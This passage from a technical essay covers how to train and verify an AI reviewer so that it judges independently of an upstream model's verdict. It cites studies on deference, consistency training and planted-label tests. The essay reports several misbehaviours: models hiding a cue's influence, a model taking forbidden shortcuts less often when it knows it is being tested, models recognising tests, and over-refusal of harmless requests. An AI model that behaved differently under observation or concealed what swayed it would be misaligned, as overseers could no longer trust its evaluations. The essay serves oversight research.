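After disclosure, the pipeline needs a way to choose between conflicting verdicts. Zhang and Shrestha found that choosing between the two models' independent answers worked better than asking the reviewer to reconsider. Reviewers shown their own independent answers beside the other model's recovered many correct answers but also returned to many of their own wrong ones. The table compares several methods with using the stronger model of each pair alone.

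| Method | Accuracy relative to the stronger model (points) |
|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker one's answer | −3.0 |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger one's answer | −1.6 |
| Small classifier chooses between independent answers | +1.2 |
| External LLM judge chooses between independent answers | +4.1 |
| Perfect choice between independent answers | +7.6 |

The classifier used the models' token probabilities, the lengths of their answers and whether the answers agreed. It had to be trained on questions with known answers. A simple rule that picked the answer with the higher average token probability didn't need such questions, but it scored 3.7 points below the stronger model. The models were open-weight, with at most 72 billion parameters, and a program could check the answers to the questions. The gains may differ for newer models or for judgments such as whether a post is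 harassment.

An external judge can be biased too. How far LLM judges follow a note depends on who supposedly wrote it, so the pipeline should present the two verdicts in random order, without saying which model gave which. The judge should also see the original evidence, for the reason Singh's experiment suggests.

If the reviewer is allowed to revise its verdict after seeing the upstream one, the pipeline should keep the reviewer's original verdict and require a reason for the change, as linear sequential unmasking does. A person can check the reason if the reviewer cites a log entry it had overlooked. But if the reviewer cites only the upstream verdict, it has added no evidence, and the pipeline can treat the case as an unresolved disagreement.

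Where one kind of error is much worse than the other, a fixed rule may be enough. The Dutch screening programme recalled a woman if either reader was concerned, which found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Using a third judge, as the English centres do, limits the false alarms but creates more work. When the first English reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 33.0 percent of the time if they knew the first reader's decision and 38.6 percent if they didn't.

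## Training a reviewer to judge independently

A pipeline can't always hide the upstream verdict from the reviewer, because the wording of the evidence or the selection of cases may reveal it. A team might instead try to train the reviewer not to rely on the verdict, but ordinary training for accuracy tends to teach the reviewer to rely on it.

Suppose a reviewer gets one point for every correct verdict. The upstream label is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer's own yes-or-no reading is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The label is right and the reading wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25 percent of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25 percent. The label is therefore right in 77 percent of disagreements, and the reviewer scores highest, averaging 0.95 points per case, by always copying it. Once it does, reading the evidence doesn't raise its score.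 Out-of-fold labels, which the upstream model produces for cases it wasn't trained on, would stop the reviewer from overrating that model, but copying would still score highest if the label really is right 95 percent of the time.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for correct answers to maths problems while showing it the answers of two other agents, one always right and one always wrong. The trained model scored 73.0 percent, but only 5.4 percent when both agents were wrong. A version trained without other agents scored 64.9 percent. The main results don't include the untrained model's score when both agents were wrong, so the reward may not have caused all of the trained model's conformity to wrong answers.

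Training on examples can have a similar effect. To create deferential models for their experiments in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models on sums in which a user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, except in some runs that the researchers excluded because the training had failed. A reviewer trained on the records of a very accurate upstream model would see much the same kind of example.

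Copying the label is the best policy only if the reviewer can't tell when its own evidence is strong. If it can recognise the cases where its evidence against the label is stronger than 19 to 1, it gets more reward by overruling the label in those cases, even when only accuracy is rewarded.

### Changing what the reward pays for

The simplest change is to randomise the labels during training, so that they are right half the time for both good and bad cases. Copying the label then earns 0.50 points per case, while reading the evidence earns 0.85. If every training label were wrong, a reviewer answering yes-or-no questions would learn to contradict the label, because always giving the opposite answer would get full marks.

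In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on two-option questions. Each question came with a claim such as "90% of people choose X", which was right half the time. A correct answer earned one point. When the claim was wrong, the model gained a further *γ*₁ for resisting it and lost *γ*₁ for following it. When the claim was right, the model lost *γ*₂ for a wrong answer and got no bonus for agreeing.

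This reward can still favour contrariness. A model that cannot determine the answer receives an average reward of (1 + *γ*₁ − *γ*₂)/2 for opposing the claim and (1 − *γ*₁)/2 for following it. Opposing it gives a higher reward unless *γ*₂ is at least twice *γ*₁.

Wang and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy with wrong claims rose from 70.1 to 83.3 percent. But its accuracy without any claim also rose, from 66.2 to 80.8 percent on 246 validation questions. A better measure of independence is the difference between its accuracy with right claims and with wrong claims, which is equivalent to a label effect.

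| Claim in the prompt | Accuracy when it was right, before → after | Accuracy when it was wrong, before → after | Difference in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (used in training) | 71.3% → 78.3% | 63.3% → 68.7% | 8.0 → 9.6 |
| Expert opinion | 69.5% → 89.4% | 60.5% → 74.0% | 9.0 → 15.4 |
| Irrelevant information | 78.8% → 81.7% | 45.9% → 73.9% | 32.9 → 7.8 |

On these questions, training made the model much less responsive to irrelevant information but no less responsive to the majority claims it had trained on. With 246 questions, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

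A trainer could also reward the reviewer for catching errors, with a penalty for overturning correct labels so that it doesn't overturn everything. In the example with a 95 percent accurate upstream model and an 85 percent accurate reviewer, the reviewer gains by objecting whenever its own reading disagrees if the reward for a catch is more than about 3.4 times the penalty (14.25/4.25). Above about 108 times, it would gain by overturning even the labels it agrees with. Between those values, it does best by reporting its own reading. Its accuracy is then 85 percent, instead of the 95 percent it would get by accepting every label, but it catches 85 percent of the upstream model's errors and raises about 3.4 false objections for each one it catches.

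Asking the reviewer for a probability avoids this tradeoff. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability that the label is right and the outcome, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A reviewer that always said 95 percent, the label's actual accuracy, would average 0.0475. One that said 99 percent when its own reading agreed with the label and 77 percent when it disagreed would average 0.040. Reading the evidence improves the score even though the label is more likely right than wrong in both cases. The pipeline can then divide the reviewer's stated odds by the label's prior odds to recover what the reviewer found.

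### The same answer with and without a cue

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains a *cue*, meaning text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. It can be done without knowing the correct answers. In most of these experiments, the cue is a user's opinion or a hint rather than an upstream verdict.

The early version comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. GPT-3.5 first answered ordinary multiple-choice questions, about half of them with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then added a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen option to each question and trained the model to reproduce its original response. If *x* is a question and *y* is the response that the untrained model gave to the plain version, training minimises

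$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cued}})$$

where *π* is the probability that the model assigns to that response. The training set had 10,000 such pairs and 10,000 ordinary instructions. A control model trained on the same kind of material without the suggestions.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer that a cue favoured. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it instead shows how often the answer changed.

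| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The weak result for arguments matters most for review, because upstream models often give reasons with their verdicts. Training changed accuracy little when there were no cues, from 62.9 to 61.5 percent. But on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent, an early sign that the model had learned to disregard too much.

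Google DeepMind's Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this output-level method with one that works on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The activation method leaves the response alone and instead penalises the distance between the activations for the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = E_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{t,l}(x_{\text{cued}}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

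Here *h* is the activation at word position *t* and layer *l*, and *h*⁰ is its value in the untrained model. The average covers only the text after the cue, where the two prompts match word for word.

Both methods helped the models resist wrong answers that users suggested. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer 67.8 percent of the time before training, 79.5 percent after output-level training and 80.1 percent after activation-level training. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0 percent and reached 89.2 percent after output-level training and 86.7 percent after activation-level training, though the gain from activation-level training could be due to chance.

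Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much, and another of their experiments shows how. They used the output-level method against *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But the share of harmless requests resembling jailbreaks that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1 to 73.1 percent. The researchers expect adding harmless examples to the training data to reduce this problem.

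### Correct cues lose their influence too

These experiments tested only wrong cues, so they could not show whether a model had learned to recognise bad advice or to ignore advice in general. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested both right and wrong cues. It compared the output and activation methods with two newer ones on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One matches the model's attention patterns, an approach from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), and the other matches how often the model gives the suggested answer.

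Before training, both models followed more than half of the cues on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. Training greatly reduced this, but it reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. Depending on the method, the reduction for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the reduction for wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy all four objectives by ignoring the cue.

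They then tried to make the output-level method selective by using the correct answers. If the model's original answer was right, they kept it as the target. If it was wrong and the cue was right, they used the correct answer instead. They dropped questions where both were wrong. The model still didn't learn to distinguish good cues from bad, and it became less resistant to wrong cues.

The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question. When the researchers moved a cue to the end of the prompt, the activation and attention methods removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused, and output-level training made Llama slightly worse. Training with cues in several positions helped when the cue came at the end, but halved the benefit for Llama when the cue came first. A team would therefore need to retest a trained reviewer whenever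 it moved the upstream label within the prompt.

Transfer to new kinds of cue was also weaker, and some of the apparent transfer was misleading. After rate matching, Gemma answered "D" to 54 percent of questions without a cue, so it appeared to resist cues that named other letters. Similarly, a reviewer that never flags anything shows no label effect.

Gupta and colleagues also tested a few *attention heads*, components that move information between words, that carry the cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they had without the cue corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. Training had evidently weakened the cue's influence without removing the pathway that carries it. Further training on harmless instructions made every model, including the original, follow cues more, so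 later updates could weaken a reviewer's resistance to them.

Methods other than consistency training can also make models disregard good advice. Shapira and colleagues found that models and prompts with less sycophancy also tended to make less use of correct new information. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for several training methods, and finds that the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the model. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told LLM judges to ignore features such as citation formatting. The judges became less biased but also worse at detecting real differences in quality.

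For a reviewer, this loss matters mainly when it makes the final decision, because otherwise the pipeline can still combine the two verdicts afterwards.

Consistency training can also strengthen deference. Africa and Mani applied seven methods, including the output and activation versions, to models they had deliberately made deferential. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42 percent of runs reduced deference. Since these methods use a model's own behaviour as the standard, a team should check that its reviewer judges well without a label before training it to behave the same with one.

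### Learning when to change an answer

A reviewer that makes the final decision should accept good corrections as well as resist bad ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to do both. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and the researchers generated several alternative replies at each turn. A reply scored one point if its answer was correct, plus one for each correct answer in the conversations that followed from it. The researchers then paired higher-scoring and lower-scoring replies to the same message and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Half of the pairs rewarded keeping a correct answer, and half rewarded accepting a correction.

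| Training of Llama 3.1 70B | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance made the model stubborn without helping it keep correct answers, perhaps because some runs learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training transferred to a separate misinformation test, reducing the share of false claims the model adopted from 60.8 to 22.7 percent.

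In the main test, another model challenged the trained model's answers. This is closer to a review pipeline than a user's opinion is, but the trained model had already given its own answer. Whether it switched depended mostly on how plausible it found each answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers predicted about 96 percent of its decisions. A reviewer could therefore still miss an upstream mistake that it also finds plausible.

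Yang and Yeung argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) that a model can't learn which sources to trust if its training data never show how reliable each one is. They trained a Qwen model with different weights on accepting advice. Raising the weight increased the share of reliable sources the model followed from 0 to 97 percent, but it also reduced the share of sources no better than a coin toss that the model rejected from 85 percent to 0.

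The solution was to state each source's reliability in the prompt. A model that is 80 percent confident in its answer should keep it when a source that is right 75 percent of the time disagrees, because the model's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the source's are 3 to 1. If the model is only 70 percent confident, it should switch. After preference training on many such cases, the model made the right choice 84 percent of the time, up from 64 percent. When it was trained only to imitate the correct responses, it chose correctly 50 percent of the time.

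The trained model deferred to sources only when they were about 10 points more reliable than the rule requires. After training on decimals, it could handle percentages but not phrases such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". It judged a source's reliability by what the source's own message stated rather than by a separate audit. The task was artificial because it gave the strength of the evidence in numbers, whereas a real reviewer must judge that strength for itself.

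Zhou and colleagues instead trained their model to judge other agents' reliability from their past answers. The model first saw only the agents' records and earned a reward for naming the most reliable one. It then saw the current question and the agents' answers. On the maths problems, this raised accuracy from 73.0 to 81.1 percent. But trust based on a good record can also mislead. Gemini 3 Flash used the same two steps without the extra training, and its accuracy fell by more than 40 percent when a previously reliable agent gave a wrong answer.

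None of these methods used real upstream verdicts from a review pipeline. *FairJudge* (2026) did train an LLM judge, on pairs of examples that differ only in features unrelated to their meaning. Unlike most upstream labels, those features carry no information about the right verdict.

### Training a reviewer to disclose what influenced it

Output-level consistency training can teach a model to hide a cue's influence. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and training penalises any response that does. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. After this training, both models were much less likely to mention a cue when it still changed their answer, even for kinds of cue they had not trained on.

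The alternative they propose, rate matching, rewards only the final answer. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. If *p* is the share of answers that match the cue, and *T* is 1 for an answer that matches it and 0 for one that doesn't, each answer to the cued prompt earns

$$r = -(p_{\text{cued}} - p_{\text{plain}})(T - p_{\text{cued}})$$

Suppose the model chooses the suggested option 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other answer gets +0.14. Mentioning the cue in the reasoning does not affect the reward.

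Rate matching reduced the influence of untrained cues about as much as output-level training did for Llama, and more for GPT-OSS. It did not significantly reduce mentions of those cues, although GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. It used 64 training questions instead of 2,048, but needed far more computing power for each one. The method doesn't require a prompt without the cue, because it can pull the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average. A team could use it to bring a reviewer's flag rates under "high risk" and "low risk" labels closer together.

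Imran and colleagues suggest going beyond not penalising disclosure by rewarding a model for mentioning a detected cue, but their experiments did not include such a reward. A reviewer rewarded for every mention could easily earn the reward by saying in every rationale that the label influenced it. Models told to look for hints already report them in many prompts that contain none.

A better reward would depend on whether the reviewer was right about the label's influence on its verdict. During training, a team could run each case several times with each label and see whether the verdict changed. The reviewer would earn the reward only if it admitted influence when the label had changed the verdict and denied it otherwise. A reviewer that always admitted influence would lose the reward on every case it had decided from the evidence.

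## Verifying independence in a running pipeline

Most teams can easily count how often their reviewer overturns the upstream model, but that count doesn't distinguish a good reviewer from a random one. Suppose an upstream model judges 10,000 cases, each with two possible verdicts, and gets 500 wrong. One reviewer overturns 300 verdicts and fixes 200 errors. Another overturns 300 at random and fixes about 15, since 5 percent of the verdicts are wrong. Both have an overturn rate of 3 percent, but the good reviewer leaves 400 errors (300 it missed and 100 it introduced), while the random one leaves about 770.

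Overall accuracy reveals little more. A reviewer that copied every verdict would be 95 percent accurate, and the good reviewer is 96 percent accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts the errors it receives, because a verifier with high overall accuracy can still accept a large share of them. Here the copying reviewer accepts all 500 errors and the good one accepts 300, or 60 percent. This rate still doesn't distinguish deference from mistakes the two models share.

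### Planting wrong labels in live traffic

A team can measure deference directly by planting wrong upstream labels. It takes past cases with known answers, attaches a wrong label to some and no label to others, and mixes them into the reviewer's ordinary queue. Suppose the reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 10 percent of the mislabeled cases and 4 percent of the unlabeled ones. The 4 percent is the reviewer's background error rate, and the wrong labels account for the other 6 points.

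Some planted cases also need correct labels, to expose a reviewer that rejects everything. The models that checked hardware designs in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. *EngTrace* (2025) accounts for this by showing an LLM judge the same step of an engineering solution twice, once with a planted mistake and once unaltered. The judge gets credit only if it flags the version with the mistake and not the original.

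The team should decide beforehand how to count answers such as "uncertain". In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), examiners at the Houston Forensic Science Center made no false matches or false exclusions in 51 planted cases, but they called 74 percent of the comparisons between different guns inconclusive. The laboratory counts a justified "inconclusive" as satisfactory. A reviewer could pass a test scored this way by rarely giving a definite answer.

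The expected answers for planted cases need checking too. When planted cases in Houston gave unexpected results, Hundl and colleagues traced them to the staff who had prepared the samples. In one case, the staff had contaminated cocaine with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports have tested security screeners in much the same way for more than 20 years. With *threat image projection*, the X-ray system adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button and learns at once whether the system planted one.

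Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Some images are much easier than others, so a score based on only a few depends heavily on luck. The researchers measured its *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. If a score has reliability *r*, a score based on *k* times as many images has reliability

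$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Doubling the number of images would raise it to 0.82, closer to what a decision about someone's job requires.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint. A score one standard deviation higher on planted images was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones. Planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

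The planted images may be easier to spot partly because some look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. The effect was small, though. The paper estimates that without the badly aligned items, screeners would miss 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent.

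The evidence that planting *sustains* detection is weaker. People are more likely to miss a target when it's rare, and planting makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The hit rate at the European airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just grown familiar with the images. The rise also made the test less useful, because scores bunched near the top. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

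For a language model that starts afresh with each case, planting is only a way of measuring.

### How many planted cases a test needs

The number depends on the difference the team wants to detect. If *p*₁ is the rate of wrong verdicts with a planted label and *p*₂ the background rate, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

cases. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. For rates of 10 and 4 percent, the formula gives

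$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.0384)}{0.0036} \approx 280$$

A pipeline that reviews 1,000 cases a day and makes 2 percent of them test cases would need four weeks to collect both groups. Smaller effects take far longer to detect. Distinguishing 6 percent from 4 percent, for example, requires about 1,860 cases in each group. A team that wants separate answers for alarms and assurances, or for several kinds of error, needs a full set of cases for each.

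Since a language model doesn't remember earlier cases, the team can save effort by having it judge every case both with and without the label. Suppose the label turns 7 percent of the verdicts from right to wrong and 1 percent from wrong to right, again a difference of 6 points. About 170 cases, each judged twice, are enough to detect that difference.

### Withholding the label at random

A team can also measure deference by randomly removing the upstream label from, say, one in ten new cases before they reach the reviewer. Because the choice is random, the labeled and unlabeled cases should otherwise be alike. If the reviewer agrees with the upstream verdict more often when it sees the label, the label is the likely cause. The team doesn't have to plant anything or know the right answers, but this method needs more cases than a label-flip test because the reviewer judges each case only once.

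In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly hid a formula's recommendations from a human judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The formula used each arrested person's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 hearings. Judge and formula agreed 75.5 percent of the time when the judge could see it and 69.9 percent when it was hidden. Deference therefore explains only about 6 percentage points of the agreement, give or take about 4. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

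Error rates are harder to compare when a decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was correct. Once a pipeline has blocked a payment, for example, nobody may ever learn whether the payment was honest. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that withholding labels at random solves part of this problem. Suppose a reviewer sees labels for one group of 1,000 payments but not for another. With labels, it lets 900 through, of which 10 turn out to be fraudulent. Without labels, it lets 910 through, of which 12 are fraudulent. Nobody knows how many honest payments it blocked in either group, but because payments were assigned at random, both groups began with about the same number. The reviewer let 890 honest payments through with labels and 898 without. The labels thus led it to block about 8 more honest payments and stop 2 more frauds, a net increase of about 6 errors. The total number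 of errors remains unknown, and differences this small could easily be chance.

### Re-judging a sample against separate evidence

To measure how many of the upstream model's real errors get past the reviewer, which neither planting nor withholding shows, the team draws a random sample of finished cases and has someone establish the right answers from sources neither model used. For a payment, this could mean calling the customer or waiting to see whether anyone disputes the charge. That person should not see the two verdicts or the reviewer's rationale, which could influence the answer.

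The pipeline's own records are a poor substitute for a direct check. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), Lei and Lei checked ten software repairs that an AI agent on their platform had announced as complete. Four of the ten failed a check for the new code in the file the agent had named. Two of those four had the code in a different file, so the repair may have been real and only the announcement wrong. Ten cases from one platform can't establish a general failure rate, but they show how a record can mislead a reviewer that relies on it.

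Another language model isn't always a good source of right answers. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), researchers planted 553 faults in the evidence for scientific claims. A program with fixed rules found all of them, while an LLM judge with the same evidence found 62 percent. The team should use a calculation or a database lookup wherever one can settle the answer.

Re-judging the verdicts a reviewer overturned takes little work. In a sample of 30 from the example with 10,000 verdicts, the good reviewer would be right in about 20 cases and the random one in one or two. Errors the reviewer missed are harder to find because they are scattered among 9,700 upheld verdicts. A sample of 1,000 upheld verdicts would contain about 31 errors for the good reviewer and 50 for the random one.

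The team can then rerun the reviewer several times on each of those errors, without the upstream label. If the reviewer now corrects an error, it had probably deferred to the label. If it still gives the wrong answer, hiding the label would not have helped.

### Keeping planted errors away from real people

A planted label could close an innocent person's account or let a real fraud through. The safest method is to send the real case through the pipeline with its real label and show the wrong label only to a second copy of the reviewer, whose verdict has no effect. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that first ran in this kind of "shadow" mode. Its verdicts appeared in a separate part of the daily report and did not affect scores or alerts. Random withholding can be done the same way, but it requires an extra call for each test case.

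A shadow copy can't test what happens after the reviewer's verdict, such as whether a later check catches the mistake. The planted case has to go through the whole pipeline to test that, as mock evidence does in Houston. The laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the sections that do the testing, invents a name, birth date and address for each case. Staff volunteers supply fingerprints, which the division registers under aliases in a local database only. It also keeps mock DNA profiles and mock cartridge cases out of the national DNA and ballistics databases. If a request uses a real police officer's name, the division tells the officer.

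A review pipeline could use similar barriers. The team would keep a list of planted cases where the reviewer can't see it, and the software would check that list before blocking an account or filing a report. The team would also use the list to keep planted cases out of training data and published statistics. Airports use a simpler barrier. After a screener finds a planted item, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat.

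### What a pass leaves open

A reviewer that passes all these checks may still not judge independently. Each check covers only the route by which it changed or removed the verdict, so the original verdict can reach the reviewer through the evidence, as in the Bitcoin pipeline, or through the selection of cases.

Passing also shows only that the reviewers catch the kinds of error the team planted. *EngTrace* planted 60 wrong digits and 60 conceptual mistakes, such as a misstated rule, in correct engineering solutions. Its four LLM judges marked at most about a third of the conceptual mistakes as errors. A team that had planted only wrong digits would have missed this weakness.

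A reviewer could reject every wrong label planted to test it and still share most of the upstream model's real errors. Planted labels usually go on cases that the upstream model would have judged correctly, and those cases tend to be easier than the ones that mislead it. Planting the upstream model's own past mistakes makes the test more realistic.

The result may not apply to the next version of the reviewer, or to the same version if it detects the test. Human analysts at the Houston laboratory also identified 51 of 901 planted cases as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each planted case they spot and uses their reasons to improve later ones.

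Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83. These scores measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of its models also distinguished test prompts from real ones internally.

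Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what it measured substantially improved their results if the description was correct, and substantially worsened them if it wasn't.

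The effect can change abruptly between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the share only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison is tentative because it covers one task and a few days' work, but it is a good reason to repeat the checks whenever the model changes.

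None of these studies measured deference to an upstream verdict. If a reviewer recognised planted cases and examined them more carefully, the test would overstate its performance. A team can check for this by asking the same model to pick out the planted cases from a mix of planted and real ones. Re-judging avoids the problem if the team draws its sample after the reviewer has given its verdicts, because there is no test to recognise during the review. If the reviewer catches a far larger share of planted errors than of real errors in such a sample, either the planted errors were easier or the reviewer recognised them as planted.
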